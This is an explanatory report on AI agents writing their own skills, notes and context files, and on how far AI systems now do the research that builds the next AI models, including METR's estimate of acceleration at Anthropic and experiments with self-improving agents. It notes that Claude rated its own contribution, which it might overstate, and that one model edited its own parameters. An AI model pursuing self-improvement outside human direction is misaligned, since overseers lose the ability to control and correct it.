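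For example, one rule might propose every cabinet that has room for a disk drive, another might eliminate cabinets without enough power, and a third might put the drive in one of the remaining cabinets. A developer who wants to change how XCON handles power then knows to look among the rules that eliminate options, instead of searching all 6,200.

This is metaknowledge about writing rules, though people still had to apply it. DEC was still writing the new version when Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential to make maintenance easier, so they could not yet compare years of maintenance with and without it. DEC considered the maintenance problem serious enough to rewrite a program that was working well.

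### Skills that agents write for themselves

Language-model agents now have their own version of a rule base, made up of skills. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with scripts and examples, that an agent can read when needed. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills.

They tested skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science, and used a program to check each result. They used 18 combinations of a language model and the software around it, and ran each task three times with skills and three times without. The skills came from people's earlier work, and could explain how to do a kind of task but not give the answer. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

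The biggest gains came when an agent lacked a specific method. In one task, agents had to use river flow records to find places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised their statistics and succeeded 1.9% of the time. The success rate rose to 68.5% with a skill that named the standard probability distribution for floods and explained how to fit it.

Most users will probably see a smaller average gain, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter for quality.

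They also had three agents write their own skills. They let each agent look at the task and its files but told it to write the skills without solving the task. A fresh session of the same agent then tried the task with those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | People's skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
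| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. Li and colleagues looked for reasons in a small number of extreme cases. In 10 of the 12 records they checked from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never looked at the skills. In a Claude Code run, the agent spent so long writing a skill that it never produced an answer. Another skill insisted that the measurements in a file were in millimetres, and agents that trusted it got an object's mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. (The benchmark's test later accepted the millimetre reading too, so this mistake is less clear than it sounds.)

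These cases don't fully explain the drop. An agent that ignores its skills should do about as well as an agent that has none, yet Codex lost 11.3 points, and missing runs can account for only about one point of that loss. *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of just 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark. Both results suggest that agents gain nothing from skills written this way, but they differ on how much the skills hurt performance.

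Even skills written by people did not help more as they accumulated. Tasks that came with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. The tasks with the longest instructions gained only 0.7 points, though there were only five. These were different tasks, so the number and length of the skills may not have caused the differences. But Li and colleagues found cases where a skill led an agent to abandon a simpler method that would have worked.

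Agents also have trouble choosing skills from a large collection. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on 84 of the same tasks, and performance fell substantially when they had to decide which skills to load and when irrelevant skills were mixed in with the right ones. In other versions of the test, agents had to search a collection of 34,000 skills. Davis wrote his meta-rules to help a program choose among its rules, and a program with 34,000 skills needs that help much more than MYCIN did.

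### Notes about a program

Programmers also give agents notes about a particular project, usually in a file called AGENTS.md that the agent reads at the start of every task. The file may describe the layout of the code, the commands for running tests and the project's conventions. More than 60,000 public projects have one, and some agents have a command that writes it.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 tasks from less famous projects whose developers had already written such a file.

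Compared with having no file, files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files. The models' files also increased the cost of a task by 20% to 23%.

The agents acted on the files. They used a tool called uv about 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code. But descriptions of the project's layout did not help them find the relevant code sooner. An agent can already read the project, so a summary that another agent wrote from the same project may contain nothing it needs.

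Gloaguen and colleagues tested only Python, which the models already know well, and measured only whether the agent completed the task. A file might still be useful for telling an agent to follow an unusual convention that no test checks. The effect on cost isn't settled either. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study, of Codex agents, in which the files reduced both the time taken and the amount of text processed.

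### Learning from experience without forgetting it

In the experiments so far, the model wrote its instructions before anybody had tried to use them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, had a model write them from experience instead. (They are a different group from the one that made the Darwin Gödel Machine.)

In an earlier method, a language model kept one set of notes and rewrote the whole set after each task. After 60 tasks the notes contained 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes at all. One bad summary had destroyed everything useful in the notes, much as one bad change to a program can remove its ability to improve.

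Their own method, ACE, keeps the notes as separate entries and divides the work into three roles:

1. The Generator attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it.
2. The Reflector examines the attempt and works out what to learn from it.
3. The Curator turns these lessons into a few new entries.

An ordinary program then adds the entries to the notes, so the language model never rewrites the whole collection. Each entry has counters for how often it has helped and how often it has done harm. Lenat gave EURISKO's heuristics a worth for a similar reason, and ACE has the same difficulty deciding which entry deserves credit.

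The researchers tested ACE on AppWorld, where agents use simulated applications such as email. An agent without notes averaged 42.4%. After learning from training tasks, it averaged 59.4% on new tasks. It still averaged 57.2% when the Reflector wasn't given the correct answers and could learn only from the results of running the agent's code.

Results were less reliable when the agent had no good way to tell whether it was right. When labelling terms in financial documents, it scored 70.7% without notes and 78.3% after learning with correct answers. It scored 71.1% after training without correct answers, and 67.3% when it wrote its notes during the test without seeing the answers. But the agent didn't always need correct answers to improve, and on financial calculations its score rose from 67.5% to 83.0% without them.

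The AppWorld results also give a rough idea of whether learning became easier. One pass through the training tasks raised the average score by 14.4 points. Repeating the tasks, for up to five passes in total, added only another 2.6 points. That is the opposite of the pattern Pitrat hoped for, though there was less left to learn from tasks the system had already seen.

ACE revises its notes but not its method for writing them. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that revises both. The system reached higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks with about a fifth as many attempts. If this result holds up elsewhere, it is a good example of Engelbart's activity C.

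### An improver that can change itself

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested activity C more directly. It extended the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a fixed procedure decided what each agent should improve. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that improves the program. The second part can rewrite both the first and itself.

The system had two tasks that weren't programming exercises. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions, which score a simulated four-legged robot's movements so that the robot can learn by trial and error. The system practised on walking, and the final test was to get the robot's body as high as possible. Each version had 100 rounds, and the table gives the median final score from five runs. A perfect score for paper review is 1.

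| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The system did much better when the improver could change, but not significantly better than the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted by hand to each job. Nobody had to adapt the hyperagents, though, so they meet the second part of Pitrat's criterion (less human help) better than the first (higher steps). On programming exercises, where the original Darwin Gödel Machine needs no adapting, hyperagents made about as much progress as it did.

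The zeros in the paper review column exaggerate the differences. The starting agent scored 0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement came from learning to use that format. An agent that used the right format and simply accepted every paper would have scored well above 0.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether what the improver had learned was useful elsewhere. They gave hyperagents that had practised on paper review and robotics a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They stopped the improver from changing itself further, let it produce up to 50 new agents, and measured how much better the best one was than the agent it started with.

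The original improver made a median gain of 0 in 50 attempts. The experienced improvers made substantial gains, also in 50 attempts, and almost all of the benefit came from the part of the program that makes improvements rather than the part that does the task. They had acquired useful methods, such as keeping a memory between rounds and tracking each version's performance. This comparison is close to the fair test of Pitrat's criterion, since the work is the same with and without the accumulated metaknowledge.

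The new job still had something in common with the old ones. Paper review and mathematics grading both require reading a technical document and giving a verdict that matches an expert's. The starting agent also failed at both because of the format of its answers, so an improver that had already dealt with this problem once had a head start.

The language models and the tests stayed fixed, as did the way of choosing parents in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. An improver that has learned once to make larger gains might not learn to make even larger ones.

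### Why do the results differ?

People wrote better skills and project notes than language models did, probably because they had found out things the models hadn't. The skill about floods, for example, recorded what hydrologists had learned. A model that writes a skill before trying the task has mostly its existing knowledge to draw on, and the agent reading the skill already has that knowledge. Models can still write useful notes for themselves. ACE used the same model in all three roles, and its notes, which recorded what happened when an agent tried a task, helped a great deal.

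Experience is useful only if the agent can tell success from failure. When an agent calls an email program incorrectly, it gets an error message straight away, but a wrong label in a financial document produces no error, so the agent may write down a bad lesson and follow it in later tasks. Nobody checked the self-written skills in *SkillsBench* before the agents used them. Testing each skill on a few similar tasks could have let the agents discard the harmful ones.

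Keeping old entries protects a system from losing what it has learned, as ACE and the archive of hyperagents both show. But XCON's developers would have been worse off if they had kept every rule about products that DEC no longer sold. A system needs to preserve entries by default and also detect when one has stopped being true. ACE's counters could help detect this, though an entry that was right a hundred times may still have favorable counts for a while after it stops being true.

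Knowledge stays useful longer when later tasks resemble earlier ones. AppWorld's tasks share a set of applications, so a lesson about the email program will probably be useful again. EURISKO's general heuristics about the Traveller game stayed useful longer than many of its ship designs. Knowledge about how to improve things may last even longer, because keeping records and comparing versions makes sense in almost any field. But such general advice is also what a good language model is most likely to know already, and AI research keeps raising problems for which nobody has worked out more specific methods.

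## How much of the design of new AI systems do AI systems now do?

By late 2026, language models were writing most of the code and running many of the experiments at some of the companies that build them. People still chose what to work on and decided which results to believe. Most of the figures come from the companies, which profit if their models look capable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most, and in the autumn it let an outside group check whether the models' help was speeding up its progress.

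### Writing code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure covers only lines that went into production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

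A program can write all of the code without doing much of the design. CAIA generated all its own code, but Pitrat still worked out what to change. Claude does more of the thinking than CAIA did, because an engineer can describe a problem vaguely and leave Claude to find a method. Counting lines of code doesn't measure this difference, because a line that implements someone else's idea counts as much as a line that contains a new one.

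The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March it asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its best model that spring, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

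Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid anyone to spend that long on those errors, so it didn't necessarily save four years of work.

All this code also needs checking, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. Claude now reviews every proposed change before it can be merged. When Anthropic tested this on old changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that led to incidents on the company's website.

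虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of work on recursive self-improvement, reports that AI writes over 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of proposed changes involve very little human interaction.

### Running experiments

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. The code must still pass correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

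Claude is clearly better than people at this task, which has a fixed goal and an automatic test. The figure of 52 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up in real training. For instance, AlphaEvolve's faster code for Gemini barely shortened Gemini's total training time.

OpenAI measured what its agents do in its researchers' daily work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under a person's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days.

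By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent's eight hours may produce much more or much less than a person's. In another sign that researchers find the agents useful, attendance fell at the office hours several teams held to help colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

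The agents still needed a lot of help. OpenAI used another AI system to classify task outcomes and found that, over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure leaves out tasks where the agent failed despite help. An intern who needs directions once a day is still useful, and OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, so an agent that can do "tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days" may still need help along the way.

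OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI points out that it had more computing power by then, so the increase can't all be due to the agents.

### When Claude "leads"

In September, Anthropic published an index that tries to cover the whole of its research and development, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

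| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large portions of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5, fully autonomous | AI finds the problem, works out what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution with no person involved |

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous.

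According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by sorting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people at the company did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate copy of Claude chose the level. Anthropic therefore relied on Claude to assess Claude's own contribution. Claude might overstate or understate that contribution, and having people check a sample of the tasks would help show whether it did.

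The rise from 1% to 26% in six months may also exaggerate how suddenly things changed. Suppose that in February a typical task needed a person to give directions three times, and by August only once, at the start. That moderate improvement would move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time.

A person also wrote the prompt for each task that Claude led. At this level, Claude can decide almost everything about how to do a task, while a person decides whether to do it.

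### Choosing the next step

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents had more freedom. They investigated whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, which matters for the safety of future systems. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

Anthropic scored each method by how much it recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60 and 80, for example, a method that reached 70 would recover 50% of the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000.

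The agents worked for about ten times as many hours as two people work in a week, but $18,000 is not much for a result like this. The larger doubt is that the agents may have found methods that suited the test better than the underlying problem, since their result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and Anthropic says setting the direction was the only meaningful part people played.

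Anthropic has tried to measure whether Claude could take over more of the work of deciding what to do next in research. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions at which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed Claude the session up to that moment and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether Claude or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

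The researcher had made a poor choice at each of these moments, which made it easier for the models to do better. Anthropic also tried 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If researchers made good and poor choices equally often, a model that beat 64% of the poor choices and 20% of the good ones would beat the researcher about 42% of the time. Anthropic's researchers presumably choose well more than half the time, which would lower that figure. Still, the models have improved, and a researcher could benefit from suggestions that are better only when the researcher's own choice is poor, as long as the researcher can tell when that is.

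Choosing the next step in a session is also easier than choosing what to study for a year. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of the total. This is weak evidence that people do the planning, because planning takes so few words that it would be a small share of the agents' output even if they made every decision. A director may need only two sentences to cancel one project and start another, and the engineers will then write thousands of lines of code. OpenAI's better evidence is its statement that people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

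### Judging the results

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work with no automatic score. They gave the agents research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors judged the agents' papers and rejected both.

Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be harsh judges of other people's answers to their questions. But the contrast with Anthropic's experiment is what we would expect if agents do best when a program can score their work. Anthropic's agents could try something, see the score and try again, whereas the agents in the other study had to decide for themselves when an argument was convincing.

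More automation can make judgment scarcer. Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them. When an agent produces many plausible improvements, researchers also have to check which ones are real. 虎嗅网 cites an analysis of self-improving systems in which checking the changes took between 75% and 94% of the total cost.

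Anthropic and OpenAI disagree a little about how much the work that AI systems can't yet do will limit progress. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with a few big ideas arriving years apart. If so, people could keep choosing research directions and progress would still become much faster. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

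### Is Anthropic moving twice as fast?

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and start monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this point. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company then invited METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to look into the claim.

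METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) gives a best estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data, including test scores for three models that Anthropic had not released.

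The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points in the year after, progress became 1.9 times as fast. The answer depends on how one does the analysis:

| Data or method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main method | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
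| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The last row casts the most doubt on the claim of a doubling. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR. The scores for Anthropic's older models may be too low, which would make the later rise look too steep and mean that the true speed-up is smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

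The apparent rate of progress also depends heavily on whether one counts unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks this interpretation fails once internal models are included, but outsiders can't test those models.

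Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other reasons METR gives for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may have improved less at other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make almost any other period look fast by comparison.

The result surprised people who knew the subject well. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a figure between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the report, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's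 research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

A modest speed-up now seems much more likely than none. It is still unclear whether the speed-up is as large as a doubling, and on METR's figures it could easily be 1.5 times.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

Faster progress could have many causes. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its computing power more quickly. Rodriguez adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and for less in late 2025.

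Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) gives more prominence to another cause. Epoch fitted several curves to past data on four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People came up with the idea for these models. But developers began to release them during METR's comparison period, so their arrival can't by itself explain why progress sped up again after October 2025.

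If METR's two guesses are right, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The new pace would be twice the old one, with AI accounting for 80% of the increase, so without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one.

That is far below the staff's own estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. People answered them quickly, and a company doesn't necessarily move faster when each person gets more done.

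Both figures could still be roughly right. If AI made half of the company's research 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the research as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. The other half might consist of waiting for a large training run to finish, or of meeting to decide which run to start.

Outsiders can't easily check METR's judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. His reason is plausible, and it is also convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and it disclosed that the redactions affected its most important evidence. Researchers at both organizations were very unsure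 how to interpret much of what they had seen.

### Does the process feed itself?

AI can speed up research without starting a process that keeps accelerating. As AI improves, it does more research work each month, but further improvements may take more work because researchers have already used the easier ideas.

Suppose the next step in AI progress takes 6 months, and each step takes 30% more work than the one before. If AI gave no extra help, the following steps would take 7.8 and 10.1 months. The table compares two ways better AI might change these times.

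| Extra research speed from each step | First step | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 40% | 6 months | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

AI helps in both rows, but each step arrives sooner than the last only in the second row. The process speeds itself up when AI's ability to do research grows faster than the difficulty of the research. These figures are invented, and the real ones are hard to measure because companies also keep adding computers and people. If progress speeds up while a company is buying more chips, the feedback from AI may still be too weak to sustain the speedup without them.

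Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was growing stronger but was not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. METR later reported that the pace had roughly doubled. This doesn't clearly contradict them, because the doubling could be a single change from one steady speed to another, while self-sustaining acceleration would keep increasing the speed.

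Estimates of the speed-up have risen with newer models, as they would if the process were self-reinforcing. Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, then 1.7 times in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR estimated 1.9 times after adding newer models. But all three figures fall within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the rise could be noise.

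METR saw no evidence of an obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the eleven weeks. The analysis behind the conclusion is among the parts that Anthropic redacted.

Google's leaders have made similar claims with less evidence. The blogger therandomarchivist reports in *2027* that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster.

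### The partnership Pitrat wanted

People now use each AI model to help build a better one. Pitrat proposed this arrangement when he doubted that human intelligence was enough. People have also handed work to AI in the order he planned, first programming and then running experiments, while keeping the parts that the system couldn't yet do.

But this doesn't mean people needed the help. On METR's figures, Anthropic without AI would still be making progress at about 1.2 times its old pace, though more slowly than with AI. People may eventually reach a point where they can't continue alone, and by then they may rely on AI so heavily that nobody will notice. Pitrat had seen this happen in the design of computers.

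Experts at the July 2025 workshop behind CSET's *When AI Builds AI* disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, and some regarded the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. That view was easier to believe when agents mainly finished lines of code. Anthropic's agents proposed and tested many hypotheses, which a compiler doesn't do, although people had chosen the question.

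Nobody has shown that AI can design better AI without people. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the code around a language model, but some researchers have let a model edit its own parameters, the numbers inside it. 虎嗅网 reports that a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, improved itself this way for eight rounds and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it hadn't seen. Smaller models gained nothing or damaged themselves, and the method has not produced a generally better model from start to finish.

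Pitrat used to leave CAIA alone for about five weeks and then study what it had done. To run a similar test today, a company would give agents its computers for a few months without telling them what to try, then compare their model with one its own researchers made over the same period. The agents would have to decide which ideas deserved an expensive training run and when to abandon a run that was going badly.
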